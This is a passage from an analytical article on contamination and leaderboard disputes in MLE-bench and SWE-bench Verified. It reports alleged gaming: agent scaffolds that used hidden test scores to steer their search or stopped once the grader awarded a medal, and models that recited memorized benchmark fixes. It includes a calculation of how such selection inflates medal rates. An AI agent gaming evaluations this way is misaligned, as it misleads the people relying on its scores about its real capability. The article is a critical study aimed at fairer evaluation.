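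Limiting an agent to curated sources may not prevent leakage if the benchmark came from those sources. A third agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers to the licensing questions, possibly because it searches curated collections such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on a test built from PubMed papers, its leakage rate was 78%. An ML agent that could search only Kaggle and research papers would have the same problem with MLE-bench and PaperBench.

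An agent can answer a medical quiz question by copying the letter C from a web page, but an agent that finds the winning wrist program still has to get it running on the benchmark's data. The size of the effect on quiz scores is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on medal rates.

### Test scores as a guide to the search

Some entries also faced a complaint about test-set feedback, where the scaffold uses scores from the hidden test while the agent is still working. This is a separate fault because it doesn't depend on anything the agent has read. An agent that had never heard of the wrist competition could benefit from it, and neither filtering the training data nor blocking the web would prevent it.

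*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) distinguishes between reading hidden test data and using an evaluator's responses to infer what it contains. MLE-bench's public tools make such inference easy because they include a command that grades a single submission. A team that runs its own agent can call it after every attempt.

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs for the wrist competition, all of which would score 0.940 on an unlimited supply of new images. On any set of 2,000 images, chance moves each score up or down by about 0.003. If the agent chooses one program by its score on a separate validation set, that program has about a 5% chance of reaching the bronze threshold of 0.945. If the agent can see the test scores and submit the program with the highest one, it has about a 99% chance of winning a medal, even though that program is no better than the others. The highest score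 will average about 0.9475.

This calculation treats each program's luck as independent. Programs tested on the same images tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so the real effect of picking the best would be smaller. But a scaffold that uses test scores to decide which programs to develop further can fit the test set more closely than one that uses them only to pick the best one at the end.

Kaggle contestants get scores during a competition, but only on part of the test data. Kaggle uses a separate, private part for the final ranking.

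In the discussion below hundredwz's submission, the user AtrixTang alleged that LoongFlow did this, using the private test score at each step to help choose which programs the agent would develop next. AtrixTang called this "search efficiency over a leaked answer key" and argued that it was equivalent to training on the test set. The author of the later survey made similar allegations about other entries.

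| Agent | Allegation | Reply or disclosure | OpenAI's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoongFlow (62.7%) | Test scores guide the search | None in the thread, though AtrixTang says the team had acknowledged it earlier | Moved to a separate table |
| Disarray (77.8%) | Uses test-set feedback | The survey says the team reported this itself | Moved to a separate table |
| Famou-Agent (up to 64.4%) | The published code ranks programs by test score | The team says feedback came only from a separate validation set | Stayed on the main board |
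| KAPSO, entered as Leeroo (50.7%) | A run stops once the grader awards a medal | Its paper openly describes this | Stayed on the main board |

The allegation about Famou-Agent is the most detailed. According to the survey, the published code gives each program a value of

1 / (1 + e^(−s)) + b

where s is the test score, with its sign reversed when lower scores are better, and b is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term is always between 0 and 1, so any program with a bronze medal outranks every program without one. The survey's author also says that the team emptied the repository on 15 March 2026, after others had raised concerns, and published no code that supports its account. If this reading of the code is correct, it is strong evidence about what the published program did. It can't prove that the team used the same program for the runs it submitted.

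The survey treats KAPSO's use of the medal as much milder than a search guided by exact scores. The agent does receive much less information, but this matters less for a benchmark that counts medals. In the wrist example, an agent that stops at the first program that earns a medal and submits it also has about a 99% chance of winning one.

### The separation and the pause

OpenAI accepted LoongFlow's entry on 20 February 2026. Users in the thread complained that closed-source entries were impossible to check. An OpenAI maintainer replied that teams did not have to publish their code, but that a leaderboard column showed whether they had.

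At first, OpenAI kept the disputed entries in the main table and added a column for known leakage. Chan and colleagues explain that they ticked this column when a team reported that its own agent had used leaked test labels. Only Disarray and LoongFlow had a tick, and OpenAI later moved both into a table of additional submissions.

The survey's author objected that this penalised teams for being open. Of the 28 entries left on the main board, 15 had published a complete implementation, eight had published part of one, and five had published neither code nor a technical report. OpenAI assumed entries followed the rules unless evidence showed otherwise, so it was safer for a team to disclose nothing.

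OpenAI then stopped accepting entries. On 14 May, a user called warlockee (2026) submitted results for an agent called Orze in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* and acknowledged a 24 April note that had paused submissions. The post includes a declaration that the scaffold gave the agent no signals from the hidden test set during its runs. The declaration doesn't cover web searches, stored advice or the language model's training data.

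In October 2026, *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* still described submissions as paused to ensure fair and comparable results. OpenAI had earlier announced a plan to repair the leaking tasks, then archive and replace the leaderboard. A second version of the benchmark would fix the false scores from known leaks, but it wouldn't remove the old solutions and logs from the web.

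### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a popular software engineering benchmark, had a similar problem. It consists of 500 problems from public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended that other developers do the same.

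One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of these 82 problems, it could score at most 83.6% on the whole benchmark. The best published score was already 80.9%.

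The other reason was that models had trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models for up to 15 turns per problem, varying the prompts to elicit memorized material. Every model could reproduce some original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.

The two faults made each other worse. In one problem, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from around version 4.1 of Django, a framework for building websites. The task was set before that version came out, so this knowledge revealed what the tests required, even though a Django engineer would be expected to have it and the release notes are ordinary documentation.

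Most of the material behind this contamination was probably first-order. SWE-bench takes its problems from bugs that programmers had already fixed, and those fixes were public before the benchmark existed. One result hints at second-order exposure, because Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its fix when asked for the problem by its benchmark ID. This is inconclusive, since the ID contains the number of the original fix on GitHub.

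OpenAI's examples show that models had been exposed to the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores, because the company didn't publish the share of problems that each model remembered. The case for dropping the benchmark is still strong, since faulty tests and remembered answers together leave little reason to trust small improvements in the top scores.

SWE-bench is only partly comparable to MLE-bench, because an agent that remembers a bug fix already has the complete answer. The MLE-bench files that leak answers are closer to SWE-bench, since an agent needs to remember only which field reveals who got a pizza.

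OpenAI now recommends password-protecting published test data and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data. These precautions work best for files that the benchmark's builders control. For example, a blogger who describes how an agent won the wrist competition is unlikely to include the marker.

### Disclosure or exclusion

Participants in the MLE-bench dispute proposed two remedies. The survey's author wanted one leaderboard with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. AtrixTang wanted a separate track for agents that use test scores, arguing that disclosing a practice doesn't make it valid.

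AtrixTang has the better argument about test-set feedback. Scores obtained with it can't support claims about future work, because a new project has no hidden answers for the agent to consult. Entries that use it shouldn't be ranked with those that don't, even with a label. People also tend to drop labels when they quote a score. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, an outside registry, attributes MLE-bench's original 17% to AIDE with Claude 3.5. OpenAI's leaderboard lists that score for AIDE with o1-preview, and 7.6% for AIDE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

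Outside knowledge is better reported in columns, because an employer may want to see an agent's score with web search, while someone testing for invention would ignore that score. A useful column would give the language model's training cutoff date, the sources of any stored advice, and whether the team had, as MLE-InsightBench does, excluded the target competitions and everything that depends on them. Searching for solutions to the target competition already breaks MLE-bench's rules, so disclosing the search shouldn't excuse it.

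The survey's objection about honesty applies to both remedies. If an entry counts as clean until its team says it isn't, teams have a reason to stay silent. OpenAI could instead rank only entries that someone has been able to check and list the rest as unverified. To be ranked, companies unwilling to publish their code would then need to let an outside auditor inspect it.

Even an open entry needs checking. Orze's reported score of 90.91% represents 20 medals in 22 competitions. But warlockee's list replaces a taxi-fare competition in the official set of 22 with one about a fictional spaceship. Orze won gold in the substitute but no medal in the taxi-fare competition, and its team blames the missing medal on an error in the grader. On the official list, the same results give 19 medals, or 86.4%.

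A stricter organiser could run every agent itself and keep the grader private. That would stop a scaffold from querying the grader for test scores, but it wouldn't make MLE-bench's labels secret. Most of them come from Kaggle's public training data, and the preparation scripts show which examples the benchmark uses. A team could therefore rebuild the test set, tune its agent on it and then submit the agent. To prevent this, the organiser would need new test data that no one else has seen.
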